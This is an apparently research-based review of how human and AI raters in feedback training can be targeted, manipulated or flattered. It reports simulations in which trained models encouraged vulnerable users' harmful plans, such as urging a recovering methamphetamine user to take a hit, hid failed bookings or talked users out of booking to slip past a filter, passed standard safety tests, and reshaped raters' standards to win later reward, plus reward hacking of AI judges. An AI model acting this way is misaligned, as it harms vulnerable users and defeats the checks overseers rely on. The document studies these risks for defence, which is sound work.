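
The researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful plans, while the others preferred sound advice. Before each message, the model received notes that described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving the rest appropriate advice.

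In one comparison, a model trained with 10% vulnerable users gave the same restaurant owner different advice depending on the notes about him. He had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted and feared losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small hit. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his three days off the drug and challenged his belief that he needed it for work.

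A small group can have this much influence partly because the training used only the conversations with the most extreme ratings. If the vulnerable 2% gave the highest ratings, their conversations could make up nearly a third of the best-rated sixteenth. Real thumbs-up ratings could have a similar effect if the few users who leave them feel unusually strongly.

### How clear the cue has to be

Notes that describe a user as gullible make targeting easy, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a model more careful at first.

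In another version, the model received no notes, and the opening messages gave only faint hints about the user. The model distinguished vulnerable users from others poorly after one message but well in two-turn conversations. When even the opening messages were identical, the only information about the user came from the rest of the conversation. The model still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, compared with 20% of conversations with the others.

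The clarity a cue needs depends on how common vulnerable users are. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{vulnerable})}{P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{vulnerable})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{other})}$$

Suppose encouraging a harmful plan gains as much approval from a vulnerable user as it loses from anyone else. Encouragement then raises the model's expected approval whenever the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If half of users are vulnerable, any cue that is more common among them is enough to meet this condition. If only 2% are vulnerable, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the others.

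A note about gullibility can easily be that distinctive, but a hint in someone's wording may not be. The simulations show that a model can target a tiny minority when the cues are explicit and a large group when they are faint. They did not test a tiny minority with faint cues.

### Tests and filters that failed to stop it

Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues ran a test for toxic language and two sycophancy tests, one of which adds a user's suggested answer to a quiz question. Scores often stayed about the same even when every user in training was vulnerable. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, so a model that behaves well without those cues will pass.

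Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been wrongly reassured.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, such as by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users could not see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

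The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, because a model might gain more influence over a longer exchange. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not rise significantly above the level for one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, so the result doesn't show that longer conversations are safe.

Every user in these experiments was a program, and some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. The researchers also decided in advance which users would reward harm. The results show that training can produce targeted influence when some raters are vulnerable and the model can recognise them, but they cannot show how often real raters meet those conditions.

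### When the author of the prompt is also the rater

Author-coupled rating could increase sycophancy even if the model learned nothing from the rater's writing. A user who asks how many days to take antibiotics for a cold mistakenly assumes that antibiotics treat colds, and still believes this when rating the answer. People may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and an independent rater is less likely to share the user's mistake. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled rating produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent rating.

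Suppose that 20% of a pool believes antibiotics cure colds. Shown one reply that agrees with this belief and one that corrects it, believers pick the agreeing reply 80% of the time, and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. If the developer assigns raters at random, the agreeing reply gets 40% of the votes, and the correction's reward is higher by 0.41. If the believers who wrote the prompts also rate the replies, the agreeing reply gets 80% of the votes, and its reward is higher by 1.39.

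If the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, training with β = 1 reduces agreement to 22% with random assignment and raises it to 63% with author-coupled rating. The pool has the same members either way, so its size and composition can't explain the difference.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture, and no later experiment appears to have done so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap between Chatbot Arena voters and Anthropic's crowd workers on invalid moral and personal claims. The crowd workers were playing the role of a user, so they may have believed less of what they typed than the voters, who were real users. But the gap is suggestive at most, because the two groups also judged different conversations.

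Separating authors from raters would not remove every reason to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that raters may also prefer a reply because it seems supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the user's belief.

A developer could test the conjecture with conversations it already has, whose authors judged pairs of replies. Independent raters would judge the same pairs. The developer would then train one reward model on the authors' choices and another on the independent raters' choices, and compare how often each favours agreement with a false belief.

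### How finished models respond to profiles and memory

Other studies have given finished models information about a user and measured how the models' answers changed. The models had not trained on these users' ratings, so the results show how models respond to such information, but not whether the models learned this from ratings.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at US colleges use the study's chatbot for two weeks for text queries they would normally put to AI models. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the person had done something wrong. The models answered without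 context, with a student's chat history, or with a profile distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
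| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. Adding unrelated conversations with no details about the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

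Information about the user mattered more when the students rated how closely short explanations of political topics matched their views. Jain and colleagues found that giving two of the models the student's chat history made no significant difference overall, but explanations matched the student's politics more closely when the model could infer them. On a four-point scale, students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher when they called the model's summary of their politics very accurate than when the model made no guess.

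Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the content of a user's profile, and not just its presence, affects how often a model agrees inappropriately. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while another user's profile made little difference. The increase with the user's own profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. When a long series of maths, science and coding questions came between the profile and the message, the average increase over no context was only 2.42 points.

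The message alone could also reveal how the user would take a correction. When given no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The two groups of messages contained different claims, so the user's attitude may not explain the whole gap.

Memory systems, which search stored notes for material related to the current message, had larger effects in some tests. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they resisted agreeing with a user's factual errors. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with each of four memory systems. These systems often retrieved notes that had nothing to do with the question.

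Most of these models have since been replaced. Two of the newer models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, showed little or no effect from a profile, so personal information doesn't have to make a model more agreeable.

Where a profile raises agreement, training on ratings could make the problem worse. In the antibiotics example, training with β = 10 raised agreement from 1% to 37%. If a profile first lifted the starting rate to 8%, the same training would raise it to 83%. This is only a calculation, and checking it would require training models on ratings with and without profiles.

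### Hiding or revealing the rater

A developer can hide hired raters from the model by leaving out profiles and memory and using prompts that other people wrote. If raters must write their own prompts, editing the prompts helps only partly. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates and similar details from the Reddit comments in their dataset. GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text with an AI model is also only a partial defence, because clues remain in the content.

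Hiding personal details also removes some that the model should use. If the user with a cold mentions an allergy to penicillin, the advice about leftover antibiotics should reflect it. A model trained only on prompts without such details gets no feedback on how to use them.

The developer can keep these details by separating the author from the rater. The author converses with the model, which may have the author's profile, and the rater judges whether the reply suits the person described. The author can choose one of a pair of replies and continue the conversation without waiting for the rater. The rater judges the same pair later, and the developer trains only on the rater's judgement.

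The developer should assign these second raters at random. If the same colleague always rates one pharmacist's conversations, the model could learn to recognise the pharmacist's writing and cater to the colleague's taste.

This arrangement takes a second person's time for every comparison. An outsider also can't know whether the author understood the explanation or wanted a shorter one. The author could rate clarity and length separately, but an author who dislikes being corrected may mark a clear correction as unclear.

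A product that remembers its users has to give the model information about them, and a developer that trains on their ratings can't afford an independent judgement of every conversation. It can pay for judgements of a random sample, but this is a weak check on targeted influence. If the model misbehaves with 2% of users, the developer needs 149 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those affected. One bad reply among 149 could also be mistaken for an isolated error. Sampling more heavily from users who seem lonely, dependent or hostile to correction would help.

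The developer can also limit when the model receives personal information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for factual correction. A model answering a question about antibiotics needs to know the user's allergies but not their politics. However, sorting relevant details from irrelevant ones is difficult to automate. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the retrieved notes, but this had limited benefit and often made useful personalisation worse.

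## Whether knowing a person makes persuasion work better

Hiding personal details from a model takes effort and can make its advice worse, so developers need to know how much those details help it persuade people. Researchers have tested this by randomizing whether a model receives information about the person it is trying to persuade. In the largest of these experiments, the information added very little to the model's persuasiveness. It could help more when the goal is a good rating, because the model can then agree with the rater.

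### Debates against GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated online for ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. Each person argued a randomly assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their opinion on a five-point scale before and after the debate. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal information.

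| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of personal information with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the information, which raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%. But the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the true effect could be large or nil. Each version debated only 150 people, too few to measure the difference well. An *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew the original article's claim that the difference was statistically significant.

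Pooling studies doesn't yet settle whether personalisation makes persuasion work better. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders, but only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation, and that one came from these debates.

### A much larger experiment

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also varied the models' training, their prompts and the information they had about participants.

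| Change | Average effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding information about the person | 8.5 points | 0.43 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 8.3 points | 2.29 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

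The gain from personal information was small but unlikely to be due to chance, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points. Developers' own training could matter far more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI applied after the initial phase were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

The reward model, the closest parallel to RLHF, was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the open models, most of the gain came without a profile of the person, and adding personal data to the reward model added only about 0.9 points.

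Models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but those claims were also less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition.

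The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A rater impressed by a dense answer could still reward the errors along with the detail, without the model needing any information about that rater.

### Why personal information added so little

Personal information helps a persuader only if people respond differently to the same message. Suppose a model picks the best of many messages, and each message's effect has a part common to everyone and a part that varies from person to person. If the model can predict a fraction *f* of the variance in the individual part, and both parts are independent and normally distributed, then personal information multiplies the benefit of choosing by

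$$\sqrt{1 + f\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{individual}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{common}}^2}}$$

If the individual part varies as much as the common part and the model can predict a quarter of its variance, the benefit rises by 12%. If the individual part has 0.3 times the standard deviation of the common part, the benefit rises by only 1%. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways.

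Tailoring a message to its reader can also fail to make it more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people in the United States either a 200-word message written by GPT-4 or no message. Messages tailored to the reader's true attributes moved opinions by 4.83 points on average, and untailored messages by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes moved opinions by 3.12 points. On two of the four issues, accurately tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than untailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more attributes, up to nine, didn't reliably make its messages more persuasive.

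One possible reason is that GPT-4 reduced each group to a stereotype and wrote messages that put off its actual members. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested one model with one style of prompt, and that later systems might do better. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar risk with donation appeals. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less money than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

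A person's own arguments might be more useful than demographic facts. The simplest method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Weighting the estimates in the study's supplement by their precision gives an average gain of 0.39 points for this method. The versions with a personalised reward model, which also used nine demographic and political facts, gained 0.67 points. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring works better with learning from feedback than with a prompt.

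These comparisons may understate how much personal information helps a model persuade, because even the models without a profile could read the person's replies. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions about three points more than short written messages from the same models. Some of that difference may have come from answering the person's objections, although conversations also give the models more room to present facts.

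Most of these experiments involved a single message or conversation, and personal information might be more useful over a longer period. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations, some received a profile based on a survey, and the rest received neither. People's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness changed more with repeated use than with personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

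### From changing minds to winning ratings

Findings about one kind of persuasion don't always hold for another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Conversations packed with information changed attitudes but had little effect on actions such as signing a petition. Rating an answer differs from both, and several features of the task could make a rater easier or harder to sway than a voter.

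The most important difference is that a persuasion experiment fixes the model's position, so information about the listener can only help it choose its arguments. A model trained on ratings can also change its position. Suppose half of the raters support a policy and half oppose it, each comparison has one reply on each side, and raters pick the reply that matches their view 70% of the time. A model that always supports the policy will win half of its comparisons. A model that is told each rater's opinion and agrees with it will win 70%. That gain of 20 percentage points requires no skill at persuasion, so the small gain in political experiments is a poor guide to how much a model gains from knowing a rater's opinion. Developers should be especially careful to hide raters' opinions on the questions they judge.

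Raters also supply far more feedback than participants in the political experiments, who gave their opinions on only a few issues. The five busiest WebGPT contractors may have made about 2,000 comparisons each, and their choices could reveal tastes that no demographic profile would predict. If individual bias is as large as estimated earlier for OpenAI's summarisation project, the formula above implies that predicting a quarter of the individual variance would increase the benefit of choosing a reply by 7%, and predicting all of the variance would increase the benefit by 26%. No model could achieve the full 26%, because some of the variation is careless error, which is unpredictable.

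A persuader may struggle to get a listener's attention, but a rater's job is to read the replies. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36. One reason the secret persuasion had so little effect was that 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage the topic. A model being rated doesn't have to wait for a topic to come up, because every comparison is a chance to win approval, and training can then magnify an advantage too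 small to matter in an election.

Other features of rating work protect raters. They usually see two replies side by side, so one reply may correct a false claim in the other, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments saw only the model's side. Developers can also train raters to look for errors and tell them that a model may try to please them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that giving people a general warning before they talked to a persuasive model helped. Payment alone probably doesn't protect raters, since Hackenburg and colleagues also used paid crowd workers.

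A hired rater may have no opinion on a stranger's question, which gives the model less to agree with, but such a rater may also defer to the model. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) put 407 people in a fictional situation they knew nothing about and concluded that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, even when the assistant has no personal information about them. Raters therefore need subject knowledge or reliable sources as well as detachment from the question.

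The closest direct evidence on ratings comes from *PRISM-X*, in which people from the earlier PRISM study compared four models. One had no personalisation, one had learned from everyone's earlier ratings, one had also learned weights for each person's preferences, and one received personal information in its prompt. Participants wrote a prompt, saw a response from each model and chose their favourite. Akbulut and colleagues report that people preferred the models fine-tuned on ratings to both the unpersonalised model and the prompted one. That result alone doesn't show how much a person's own ratings added, because one of the fine-tuned models had learned only from the whole pool.

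## Keeping the same raters or rotating them

A developer who hires raters also has to decide how long to keep them. The longer a rater stays, the more a model can learn about that person's tastes, and the more time the rater's standards have to shift. The model's replies might also change the rater in ways that raise its later scores. Replacing raters limits these effects but loses their skill. No published experiment appears to have compared models trained with fixed and rotating raters, so the evidence comes from theory, simulations and studies of human officials and auditors.

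### Learning one person's tastes

A long stay helps a model target a rater only if the model can recognise that person. Each judgement then reveals a little about the rater's individual bias, mixed with noise. If the noise in one judgement has λ times the variance of the bias, *k* relevant judgements let a model predict this fraction of the variance in the bias:

$$f = \frac{k}{k + \lambda}$$

If λ were 4 (an invented value), the model could predict half of the variance after four judgements and 90% after 36. Averaged over a rater's whole stay, it could predict about 24% if the developer replaced each rater after four relevant judgements, and 73% if each rater stayed for 36. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 replies, the unearned part of the winner's score would be about 0.7 with the short stays and 1.5 with the long ones, compared with 0.22 for a large pool of raters whom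 the model can't recognise.

These figures assume that the developer updates the model after every judgement. Real training uses a large batch of judgements for each update, so a rater may leave before the model can use what it learned about them.

### Drifting standards

Raters can also change without any attempt to sway them, as they get tired, learn the subject or get used to better answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that reinforcement learning assumes the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward, whereas human preferences constantly drift. Their argument is conceptual, and few studies have measured drift among hired raters. The clearest evidence so far comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters became harsher towards unchanged models.

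If a rater becomes equally harsh towards every reply, their comparisons stay the same. A change in which replies the rater prefers is more serious. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply about antibiotics 40% of the time in January and 60% of the time in June. A reward model trained on equal amounts of data from both months would be trained on an even split, which doesn't match the raters' views in either month.

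Developers can look for drift by showing raters some old pairs again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking raters against their own earlier answers, because an expert may disagree with a careful rater for legitimate reasons. In their model, a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. If a rater is careful 80% of the time and clearly prefers one reply, the two answers will match 82% of the time. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion as a cause of careless ratings, but their model doesn't show how quickly it sets in.

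The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish fatigue from a change in taste. A tired rater should switch in both directions, while a rater whose taste has changed should switch mostly one way, such as from preferring sourced answers to preferring confident ones. Replacing the rater would end either problem, but the new rater may start with a different standard.

### When changing the rater pays

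A model could also gain by giving up some approval now to make a rater easier to please later. Suppose a rater who dislikes answers without sources judges the same model in two rounds. In round 1, the model can give an ordinary answer, or one that also argues that only unsure assistants cite sources. The argument irritates the rater and lowers the score, but it also persuades them, so in round 2 they no longer mind missing sources.

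*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a game to test learning algorithms. The scores below are adapted from that game, with one point added to each payoff. The model gives an ordinary answer in round 2 in every case.

| Answer in round 1 | Score in round 1 | Round 2, same rater | Total, same rater | Round 2, new rater | Total, new rater |
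|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| With the argument against sources | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The argument raises the total by half a point if the same rater returns, but lowers it by half a point if a new rater takes over, because the model has given up points to change someone who never comes back. If the same rater returns with probability *p*, the argument changes the expected total by *p* − 0.5, so it raises the expected total only when the rater is more likely than not to return.

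Over more rounds, a system can raise its total score by changing a rater, even if the change lowers its score at first. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first conspiracy recommendation at −100 and, once converted, each further one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, it gets 10 a step. Converting him therefore gives a lower total over two steps (0 against 20) but a higher one over three (100 against 30). Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for simple settings with two possible states of mind, that a system maximising total score over a long enough period will change a person if the changed person gives higher average scores in the long run.

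A shorter period isn't always safer. Clickbait earns clicks at once but loses the reader's trust later, so a system scored only on the next click has a stronger incentive to use it.

The same numbers would also describe a fitness assistant that nags a tired user who is later glad of it, so the arithmetic can't distinguish manipulation from teaching. An explanation of why antibiotics don't cure colds may annoy a rater today but make them a better judge next month. Developers therefore shouldn't look for raters who never change.

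### Training that could reward the change

Ordinary RLHF doesn't directly reward a policy for influencing a rater now to get higher scores later. The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so a reply can't change how later replies are scored, and each reply is credited only with its own score. The policy can still learn to win a rater over within a single reply, which is how Carroll and colleagues interpret sycophancy.

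The incentive can appear if training credits a reply with later scores, for example by rewarding the model for the total of a user's ratings over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues tried longer conversations and found no significant rise in harm, though their trials were unstable.

Another way is to train on a long-term measure, such as whether a user comes back next week. Carroll and colleagues show that even a system that picks only one reply at a time approaches the behaviour of one that plans over the whole period if the developer repeatedly deploys it, measures the long-term result and retrains on that result. The proof needs accurate predictions of the long-term result, which are hard to get when users and products keep changing.

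Choosing between versions of a model can have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training, which trains many copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy learned only from its immediate reward, and without selection, such learners almost never gave up reward now for more later. With selection among large populations, they often did, because copies that had made the sacrifice earlier scored better at selection time.

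One algorithm learned to make the sacrifice without any selection or long-term reward. It estimated each action's immediate reward from experience and usually repeated the action that looked best, so it often made the sacrifice just after an earlier sacrifice had raised its score. As a result, it overestimated what the sacrifice earned. In three of five runs, it kept choosing the sacrifice 80% to 90% of the time. Repeated RLHF with the same raters might cause a similar error if a model that argues against sources is always judged by people it has already convinced. Nobody appears to have tested this with a language model and human raters.

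To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, the next learner got the benefit. This cut the behaviour to near its original level in the simple tests, although in one set-up it still occurred as much as 20% of the time. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made readers' interests change faster and further. In that simulation, showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so it can't show how easily real readers' interests change.

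Product trials can use a similar remedy. If two versions of a chatbot each have their own users for a month, and the developer compares ratings from the last week, a version that has lowered its users' standards gains an advantage. If the developer instead assigns a version at random for each conversation, lower standards help both versions, and the advantage shrinks.

### What a stable pool is good for

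Raters need time to learn the job. If a new rater takes 50 hours to reach full skill, raters who are still learning do 10% of the work when each rater stays for 500 hours, and 50% when each stays for 100. Specialists are also scarce, so a developer that has found twelve good pharmacists may not find another twelve next month.

Raters who stay longer are also easier to assess. For the rater who matches their own earlier answers 82% of the time, an estimate from 100 repeated pairs has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. Those repeats would make up a third of the work of someone who leaves after 200 other comparisons. Replacing the whole pool also makes it hard to tell whether a rise in scores came from a better model or more lenient raters.

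Experienced raters might get better at spotting misleading answers. A rater who has found five invented references in a model's answers will probably check the sixth. But raters need feedback to improve. A rater who never learns that a booking failed can keep approving false reports that it succeeded. A fixed set of checks may also become predictable, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. Developers should therefore tell raters about errors they missed and vary the checks they ask for.

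### Evidence from officials and auditors

Governments rotate officials because a long relationship makes bribery easier. Abbink (1999) tested this in *Staff Rotation* with a 30-round game. In each round, a participant playing a firm could offer a bribe to another playing an official. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm but cost each of 16 other participants money. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings. Some pairs stayed together throughout, and others changed at random every round.

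| | Fixed pairs | Changing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in the game's currency | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Harmful decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |

The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. The changing pairs came from groups of only three firms and three officials, though the players didn't know this. A firm therefore met the same official about every third round but couldn't recognise them. This suggests that hiding raters' identities may provide some of the benefit of rotation even when the same raters return.

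Firms in the changing pairs still tended to offer larger bribes after a favourable decision than after an honest one, although they were probably paired with someone else. The difference was 1.20 units, compared with 3.43 in fixed pairs. A model can likewise reuse what worked on one rater with the next, and rotation doesn't prevent this if both raters have the same weakness.

Later experiments also found less corruption with rotation, but not always at the same stage. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) reports that just as many firms offered bribes with rotation, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries reciprocated less often when paired with strangers.

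A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that limiting how long evaluators work with the people they evaluate isn't enough to keep their reports honest. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that 29% of the audits under this system falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit.

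For about half of the 473 factories, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories' pollution fell too. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment.

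Evidence on company accounts is less clear. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) reviewed 128 studies and found the evidence growing but fragmented, with results tied to particular countries. A newer study, *Mandatory audit partner rotation and earnings informativeness in the bond market* (Xiao and Qin, 2024), does find a benefit. It reports that the bond market responded more strongly to companies' earnings in the years just after the partner in charge of the audit had to change.

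Bribed officials and dishonest auditors usually know what they are doing and profit from it. A rater who prefers a flattering answer earns nothing extra and may not notice the flattery. The threat of punishment therefore won't help an honestly mistaken rater, and there is no corrupt deal for rotation to break up. Repeat measurements like those in Gujarat suit this problem better. A developer could have someone with the source material and more time re-judge a random fifth of each rater's comparisons.

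### Choosing a schedule

In a pool with steady turnover, rotation reduces experience and exposure together. If a developer replaces the longest-serving tenth of the pool each month, the average rater at any time has worked 4.5 full months and has 4.5 left. The rater gained skill during the months already worked, and in the remaining months a model could benefit from having changed the rater. The table weights both averages by each rater's share of the work.

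| Schedule | Average months served | Average months still to serve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everyone every month | 0 | 0 | Every rater is new, and standards may jump each month |
| Replace everyone every ten months | 4.5 | 4.5 | Standards may jump when the pool changes |
| Replace a tenth every month | 4.5 | 4.5 | Newcomers may copy older raters' habits |
| Keep a fixed pool and assign work at random | Rises throughout the project | Falls as the project nears its end | Changed raters still judge the same model |
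| Give half the work to a core that loses a tenth each month, and half to outsiders who serve one month | 2.25 | 2.25 | Outsiders may lack the skill for hard questions |

Replacing a tenth of the raters each month is usually better than replacing all of them every ten months. The model's average exposure to each rater is the same, but the monthly schedule always leaves experienced raters in the pool, so the developer can compare newcomers with them on the same pairs. Newcomers should judge those pairs before discussing them with anyone.

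Randomly assigning raters from a fixed pool stops a rater from following one user's conversations or one version of the model, but a model can still learn about a rater it can recognise. If every conversation involves the same model, random assignment also doesn't reduce the number of raters the model influences.

A developer can keep specialist raters while limiting their influence by combining a stable core with a changing group of outsiders, provided that the outsiders' ratings count in training. If the developer trains only on the core's ratings, the outsiders can reveal a problem but not reduce the model's incentive to cause it. The outsiders' judgements can also be used to test the model on new raters.

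If a change in the rater lasts, monthly replacement is the only one of these schedules that removes the incentive in the two-round example. A model that gives up half a point once to gain a point in each later month still gains overall when the raters it has changed stay only 2.25 more months on average. Changing the training is cheaper than replacing skilled people every month. A developer can keep experienced raters if they judge replies to strangers' questions, the model receives nothing that identifies the raters, and no reply gets credit for later ratings. Where raters hold long conversations with the model, or the developer selects versions by how users rate them weeks later, the developer should replace raters more often and use the same raters for competing versions.

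## AI models as raters

An AI judge can rate responses all day at low cost and remains available throughout the project. A developer who trains a model against a single judge has the smallest and most fixed pool possible, with an effective number of raters of 1. The model needs no cue to identify the rater, because every response goes to the same judge. It also gets far more practice on that judge than it could get on a person. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a judge could give up to 30,720 verdicts in one training run, while WebGPT's busiest contractors each gave perhaps 2,000.

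With only one judge, there is no difference between individual and shared bias. The judge's biases stay the same throughout training, so a model can raise its score by catering to them without improving its answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as reward hacking.

### Higher scores without better answers

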